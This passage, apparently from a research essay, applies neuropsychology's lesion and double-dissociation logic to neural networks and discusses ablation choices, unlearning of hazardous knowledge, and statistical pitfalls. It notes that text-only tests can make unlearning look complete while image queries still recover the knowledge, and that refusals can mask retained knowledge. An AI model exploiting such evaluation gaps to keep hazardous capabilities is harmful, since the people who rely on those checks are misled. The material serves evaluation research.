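Before unlearning, the model scores 38 points higher with the picture than without it, so the questions depend on what the picture shows. It scores higher still with the description, which suggests that it knew enough to answer some questions but misread the picture. After unlearning, it has lost most of its ability to answer from the description but can still answer from the picture. A developer who tested only with descriptions would think the unlearning had worked, even though a user with a photograph could still get nearly everything the model offered before.

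If the score with the picture had also fallen to 20%, damaged vision would be an unlikely cause, because the score with the description doesn't depend on vision. The model might have lost a shared store of knowledge or two separate ones, or it might have learned to avoid the topic. Refusals can be hard to spot. SecureBio checked for them and found none from GPT-5.5 on this test, but Reflection AI counted any answer that didn't match as wrong, whatever the reason.

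## How well the objections about patients apply to networks

Neuropsychologists have to work with whatever injuries strokes, infections and accidents produce. Some objections to double dissociation are about these poor experimental conditions, and most of those don't apply to a network, which an experimenter can copy and damage at will. Other objections are about the inference itself and apply however clean the lesion is. Using the method on networks also raises problems that don't arise with patients.

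### Objections that networks remove or ease

Strokes follow blood vessels, so they tend to damage the same groups of brain areas. *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* shows this pattern in 581 stroke patients. *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped* (Mah, Husain and colleagues, 2014) showed that because of this pattern, the usual analysis, which considers each small piece of brain separately, puts functions in the wrong place. Each area then seems necessary for whatever its neighbour does. This objection doesn't apply to ablation in networks, because an experimenter can ablate either part alone, or both. It still applies to unlearning, where the experimenter doesn't choose which weights change.

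Researchers also seldom know what a patient could do before the injury. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* calls lesion studies only "quasi-experimental" for this reason, since a patient may already have had small, unnoticed strokes. This objection doesn't apply to a network, because the experimenter can ask the intact model the same questions. Comparing two copies of one model also doesn't depend on universality.

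Ramminger, Peper and Wendt (2023), in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, describe objections that go back to the neurologist Kurt Goldstein. One is that patients often regain part of a lost ability, which suggests that an extended network can perform it. This objection partly applies to models. A model with fixed weights can't recover over weeks, but its later layers can compensate within a single forward pass, the run through the layers that produces each token. Experimenters can estimate this compensation by comparing the loss after damage with the damaged part's direct contribution, as McGrath and colleagues did.

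Goldstein also observed that a lesion rarely abolishes one ability and leaves all the others intact. As Ramminger and colleagues point out, a believer in modules can reply that the injury wasn't confined to one module, while a critic can count the same patient as evidence against modules. The believer's reply is weaker for a network, because the experimenter can shrink the lesion, move it and try again. But the believer can still say that the experimenter damaged the wrong kind of unit.

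Researchers can also control the severity of damage in a network, which they can't do in patients. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) zeroed 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the weights in one component of a layer at a time, in five models with about a billion weights each. Varying the severity doesn't eliminate resource artefacts, but it makes them easier to detect, since the experimenter can look for a crossover at many combinations of severity instead of relying on two patients.

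Being able to damage several sites together matters more in larger models. When Roll and colleagues lesioned single layers of a model with 7 billion weights, they detected no symptoms of aphasia. When they zeroed 25% of the weights in one feed-forward component across several layers, 41% of the answers fell into repetitive loops. The same damage to one attention component produced loops in about 2%.

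### Objections that remain

The objection about overlapping systems applies in full to networks, even though researchers have access to every weight. Two tasks that use the same parts to different degrees can dissociate in a network as easily as in a brain, as Plaut showed with a network.

A patient's loss of an ability can also depend on the situation. Ramminger and colleagues cite the observation that a patient may fail to recall a word when naming something but still produce it when scolding someone. The nearest equivalent in a language model is a change in the prompt's wording. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits even when the task is the same, so a lesion that abolishes the answer to one phrasing may not affect the answer to another.

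As in patients, a part of a network can be necessary for a task without storing the knowledge the task requires. Jonas and Kording's transistors were necessary for particular games without being specialised for any of them. For language models, *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) separates the parts that look up a fact from those that extract it for the answer. To find where a model looks up an athlete's sport, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the sport from the activity at each layer, and chose the layers where accuracy rose sharply. Searching for the parts that most affect the answer can instead find those that extract the fact. Damaging them may stop the model from stating a fact that it could still retrieve by another path.

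The classifiers have the opposite weakness, because they can detect information that the model never uses. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) therefore tests separately which units carry information about the answer and which of these the network relies on. A unit that passes both tests is a better candidate for part of a store, although it might only be passing on what an earlier layer retrieved.

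### Different damage in the same place

Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, showed that the way a simulated brain is damaged can make a large difference. Researchers who run such simulations have usually assumed otherwise, with some support. Plaut and Shallice got equivalent deficits from three kinds of damage, and Bullinaria and Chater found only minor differences among five.

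The network had an amodal hub connected to separate units for names, verbal facts and visual features. Matthew Lambon Ralph and colleagues had used this design to explain why semantic dementia impairs knowledge of all kinds of things, while brain infections like JBR's often impair knowledge of living things most. Cutting connections at random impaired the network's knowledge of animals and artefacts equally, as in dementia. Adding random noise to the weights impaired its knowledge of animals more, as in the infections. On this account, the two diseases could damage the same system in different ways.

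Guest and colleagues trained 20 networks on each of two sets of 48 items. Both sets followed the same general principles, with animals resembling one another more than artefacts do. The researchers then damaged the networks in four ways and tested whether they could name objects from their visual features.

| Damage | First set of items | Second set of items |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting connections | No clear difference | Artefacts worse |
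| Adding noise to weights | Animals worse | Animals worse, by less |
| Removing hub units | Animals slightly worse | Artefacts slightly worse |
| Shrinking all weights | Animals slightly worse | Artefacts slightly worse |

The first set reproduced the earlier result. With the second set, cutting connections and adding noise produced opposite deficits, although both acted on the same connections throughout the network. If the experimenter chose doses that gave the two damaged networks the same average accuracy, and the opposite deficits remained, the result would be a crossover even though the lesions were in the same location.

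When Guest and colleagues generated 20 versions of the second set, the results for cutting connections and adding noise generally held, but those for the other two kinds of damage were less clear. The two sets gave different results partly because animals had about 42 features each in the first set and 36 in the second, while the number for artefacts hardly differed. Raising the number for animals in the second set to the level of the first reproduced the first set's results.

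The kind of damage doesn't always matter this much. In a second network, which had learned the steps for making tea and coffee, four of five kinds of damage produced the same pattern of errors, and only shrinking all the weights produced a different one. Guest and colleagues conclude that a modeller can't attribute a result to the network's architecture without also varying the training set and the damage.

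Text and images differ in ways that could have a similar effect. A photograph may enter a model as hundreds of tokens and a name as two or three, so noise and deletion might affect the two forms of question differently even if both draw on the same store. An experimenter who finds a dissociation with one kind of damage should check that it also appears with another.

### What to put in place of a missing part

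An experimenter who ablates a unit has to choose what value to give its activity, and this choice can change the conclusion, as an invented example shows. Suppose a unit's activity is always 10 on written questions. On picture questions, it is 12 if the picture shows virus A and 8 if it shows virus B, and half the pictures show each. On picture questions, later layers identify virus A from values above 10 and virus B from values below 10, and they guess at exactly 10. If the value falls below 5, they produce gibberish on both kinds of question.

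| Replacement for the unit's activity | Text questions | Image questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Zero | 0% | 0% |
| The average, 10 | 100% | 50% |
| Its value on the same kind of question about the other virus | 100% | 0% |

The unit carries information only about pictures. Setting it to zero produces an association, which an experimenter might take as evidence of a shared store. Replacing its value with the average produces a single dissociation. Replacing it with the value from the other virus produces a larger one, because this gives the later layers false information as well as removing the true information.

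Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two effects deletion and spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they replace a part's activity with the constant that does the least damage. No method that removes all information about the input can do less damage on average, because a random replacement amounts to picking a constant at random, and the average damage across constants can't be lower than the damage from the best one.

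They tested this on GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. For the median component of the model, substituting the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as substituting zero, 33.0% as much as substituting the average, and 17.7% as much as substituting values from random other inputs. So most of the damage the usual methods measured was spoofing. But the best constant depends on the task, so an experimenter who fitted one for text questions and another for image questions would be comparing two different lesions. A fair test needs a single constant fitted to both kinds of question.

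Roll and colleagues obtained similar results whether they set weights to zero or replaced them with their averages. But *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that researchers have to keep more of a model to preserve its performance when they use zeros, probably because a zero from an irrelevant part can disturb relevant parts in later layers.

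Replacement values are one of many choices that researchers can reasonably make differently. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied seven such choices, including the kind of ablation, the measure of success and the wording. It again used GPT-2 small and sentences of the same kind. Of the 7,561 analyses that produced a circuit, 47.9% placed it mainly in the early layers and 43.6% mainly in the late ones. Circuit size explains part of the disagreement, but even two circuits of the same size had a 27% chance of pointing to different layers. These figures come from one small model and one task, so they may not apply to larger models, but they show that a second researcher with the same model and software could reasonably report a different lesion site.

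### Which units to damage

Neurons are convenient to lesion, but a model's features need not line up with them. Suppose that the feature for a virus raises the activity of two neurons by (1, 1), and the feature for a mineral changes it by (1, −1). Disabling the first neuron removes half of each feature, so the two subjects seem to share a system. The experimenter could instead remove one direction from the activity **a**, using

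**a**′ = **a** − (**a** · **d**)**d**,

where **d** has length 1. If **d** points along (1, 1), this removes the virus feature completely and leaves the mineral feature untouched. In a real model, there may be more features than neurons, so their directions can't all be at right angles, and removing one will disturb others.

Several neurons may also carry nearly the same signal. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, examined a method that finds a few neurons whose activity predicts false answers. It picked between 4 and 10 of the 348,160 neurons in Gemma 3 4B, depending on the questions. Of 22 neurons chosen across three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron the method had left out. When the researchers repeated the search on resampled data, on average between 45% and 69% of the neurons picked in either of two searches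 were picked in both.

Disabling nine of these neurons lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%. Disabling random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so only about 1 point of the drop was specific to the chosen neurons. The chosen neurons do predict false answers, but they probably belong to larger groups that carry the same signal. A more cautious search would test groups of correlated neurons first and divide a group only where the data support it, as *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* does.

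Experts in a mixture-of-experts model are a more natural unit to lesion. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared lesions to experts with lesions to groups of neurons in a similar model without experts. The expert lesions had more localised effects, but the researchers caution that this may partly reflect how the model assigns tokens to experts. If a vision-language model sent image tokens to one expert and text tokens to another, lesioning each would produce a double dissociation, even if both experts only recognised the subject and a later layer held the facts about it.

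### Unlearning has no clear lesion site

Unlearning changes many weights at once, and usually nobody knows which weights held the knowledge. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing those weights in advance. They taught language models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights personal details of invented people, such as email addresses. Training on each group of people could change only the weights assigned to that group, a random 5% of most of the model's weights. The researchers then checked whether unlearning changed the weights that held the details.

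Their score is the probability that unlearning changed a randomly chosen weight in the right set more than a randomly chosen weight outside it, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515. When the researchers gave a simpler method the location of the right set, it scored 0.915. Yet judging by the models' answers, the two methods made them forget the addresses almost equally well. A developer could therefore see a clean behavioural loss even when the changes were almost unrelated to where the model stored the information.

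The difference appeared when Boglioni and colleagues tried to recover the addresses by training on other people's details. The method that was given the location leaked the fewest addresses, though for numbers such as phone numbers the best existing method was equally resistant. Knowledge scattered over random weights may not resemble what ordinary training produces, so the scores for an ordinary model could be better or worse. Nobody could calculate those scores, because in an ordinary model, checking one method of locating knowledge against another shows only whether the two agree.

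Further training can also move the circuits that an experimenter has located. According to *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), circuits for skills that depend on attention change drastically during training, while those for factual knowledge, including the knowledge tested by WMDP's biology questions, are more stable. This problem should therefore affect experiments on hazardous facts less, but the circuits located for a skill before unlearning may not be the ones that support it afterwards.

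### Choosing and testing on the same questions

An experimenter who searches for the lesion that best separates two tasks, and then reports the separation on the same questions used in the search, will find a separation even if none exists. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this error circular analysis, or "double dipping".

Suppose someone tries 1,000 lesions, none of which is selective. On a particular set of questions, each lesion still changes the text score and the image score at random, with a standard deviation of 3 points for each score. The difference between the two changes then has a standard deviation of 3√2, or about 4.2 points. The most extreme of the 1,000 lesions in one direction will be about 3.2 standard deviations out, so it will seem to hurt text about 14 points more than images. The most extreme lesion in the other direction will seem to hurt images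 more than text by about the same amount. Together they form a convincing crossover, but the expected difference for both on new questions is zero.

Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, avoided this by choosing units with one set of pictures and testing the lesions on another. Their network had learned only to tell pictures apart, without category labels. They found units that responded most to faces, bodies, scenes or written words, disabled each group in turn, and measured the loss of accuracy on 1,000 categories of object. The losses from different lesions were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02. So networks can develop real specialisation that nobody designed, and a lesion experiment can detect it using pictures that played no part in choosing the units.

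New questions should also differ in wording. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* found that the kind of data used to train the classifier guiding its lesions constrained the lesions' effects. Even a new sample of similar questions can change the result. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that resampling the data changed which circuits its methods discovered and made those circuits less faithful to the full model.

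### One model is one case

A researcher can lesion a model 500 times in an afternoon, but it would be a mistake to count the results as 500 independent cases. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, describes the same mistake in neuroscience, where researchers may treat many measurements of one animal as if they came from many animals. In the journal issue Lazic examined, 12% of papers made this mistake and another 36% may have.

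Suppose 100 lesions in each of three models show average selective losses of 20, 18 and −2 points. The overall average is 12 points. If we treat the three models as the sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −18 to 42, so the results don't even establish the direction of the effect for models in general. Wrongly treating the 300 lesions as independent could make the average look very precise.

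Making many lesions in one model is still useful for a claim about that model, which may be all a developer needs before releasing it. A general claim requires models with different random starting points and different architectures. Guest and colleagues could train 20 small networks for each condition, but few researchers could do that with a large vision-language model. Using several model families instead takes less compute. Roll and colleagues found similar patterns of symptoms in three families, though their main models were all small.

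### An experiment to separate the arrangements

A better experiment could use two harmless subjects, such as plant viruses and minerals. Every question would ask for a fact that isn't visible in a picture, such as where a virus was first found, and would come in one form with a name and another with a photograph. This gives four sets of questions. The experimenter would keep only facts that the intact model knows equally confidently in both forms, and would then proceed as follows:

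1. For each set, find the groups of units whose replacement with an average value lowers the score most.
2. Lesion each site at increasing doses, and do the same to random units from the same layers with similar typical activity.
3. Test with new wording and new photographs, both on the facts used to find the site and on others.
4. Lesion the text site and the image site for one subject together, then search the damaged model for backups.
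5. Retrain the damaged model on written questions about half of the lost facts, with the lesioned units still disabled, and test it on the other half.
6. Repeat everything with other replacement values, random seeds and architectures.

The third step includes facts not used to find the site, because a model may store each fact in different weights. If a lesion there removes only the facts used to find the site, but removes them under any wording, the site could be a real store for those facts. If the lesion also removes other facts, it has damaged something shared by facts across the whole subject.

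Testing a second subject shows whether a loss is specific. If a lesion found with written questions about viruses also ruins the model's answers to written questions about minerals, it has probably damaged the processing of names in general.

To tell whether the lesions had damaged two stores or two routes, the experimenter could borrow a test from optic aphasia and describe a virus in writing without naming it. The model should still be able to give the fact if the lesion had only cut the route from the name, but not if it had destroyed a store that serves all written questions.

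The table gives the predictions for the lesion found with written questions. The lesion found with photographs should show the reverse in the second and third arrangements. In every case, the model should still be able to answer questions about the other subject.

| Arrangement | Name | Photograph | Written description | After both lesions | Untrained facts after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
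| Amodal store, store damaged | Fails | Fails on the same facts | Fails | Little further loss | Mostly stay lost |
| Amodal store, route damaged | Fails | Survives | Survives | Only the description survives | Return if many names share the damaged step |
| Modality-specific stores | Fails | Survives | Fails | All fail | Mostly stay lost |
| Redundant storage | Survives | Survives | Survives | All fail only if the lesions hit every copy | Mostly stay lost once every copy is gone |

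Before using the procedure on an ordinary model, the experimenter should test it on models whose arrangement is known, built the way Boglioni and colleagues placed their facts. For an amodal store, they could teach facts only in writing, confine them to chosen weights, and confirm that the model can also state them when shown a photograph. For separate stores, they could teach the written and pictured forms to different weights. For redundant storage, they could teach the same facts to two sets of weights, disabling one set while training the other. If the procedure can't identify these arrangements, its results on an ordinary model would mean little.

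Some results would be ambiguous even if the procedure passed. Retraining might teach a model with separate stores to use its image store for written questions. A model might also have learned some descriptions together with their answers, in which case a surviving description wouldn't prove that names and photographs share a store. If neither single nor joint lesions had any effect, a third copy would explain the result as well as a search that missed the right units. A model could also store well-known facts in several places and obscure ones in only one, so the experimenter would have to compare the arrangements fact by fact.

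Plant viruses are also an imperfect substitute for dangerous ones. When the questions are about dangerous viruses, a lesion could change the model's refusals as well as its knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test measures the ability to troubleshoot laboratory procedures. This ability draws on many facts and several steps of reasoning, so the network may have no single arrangement for it.
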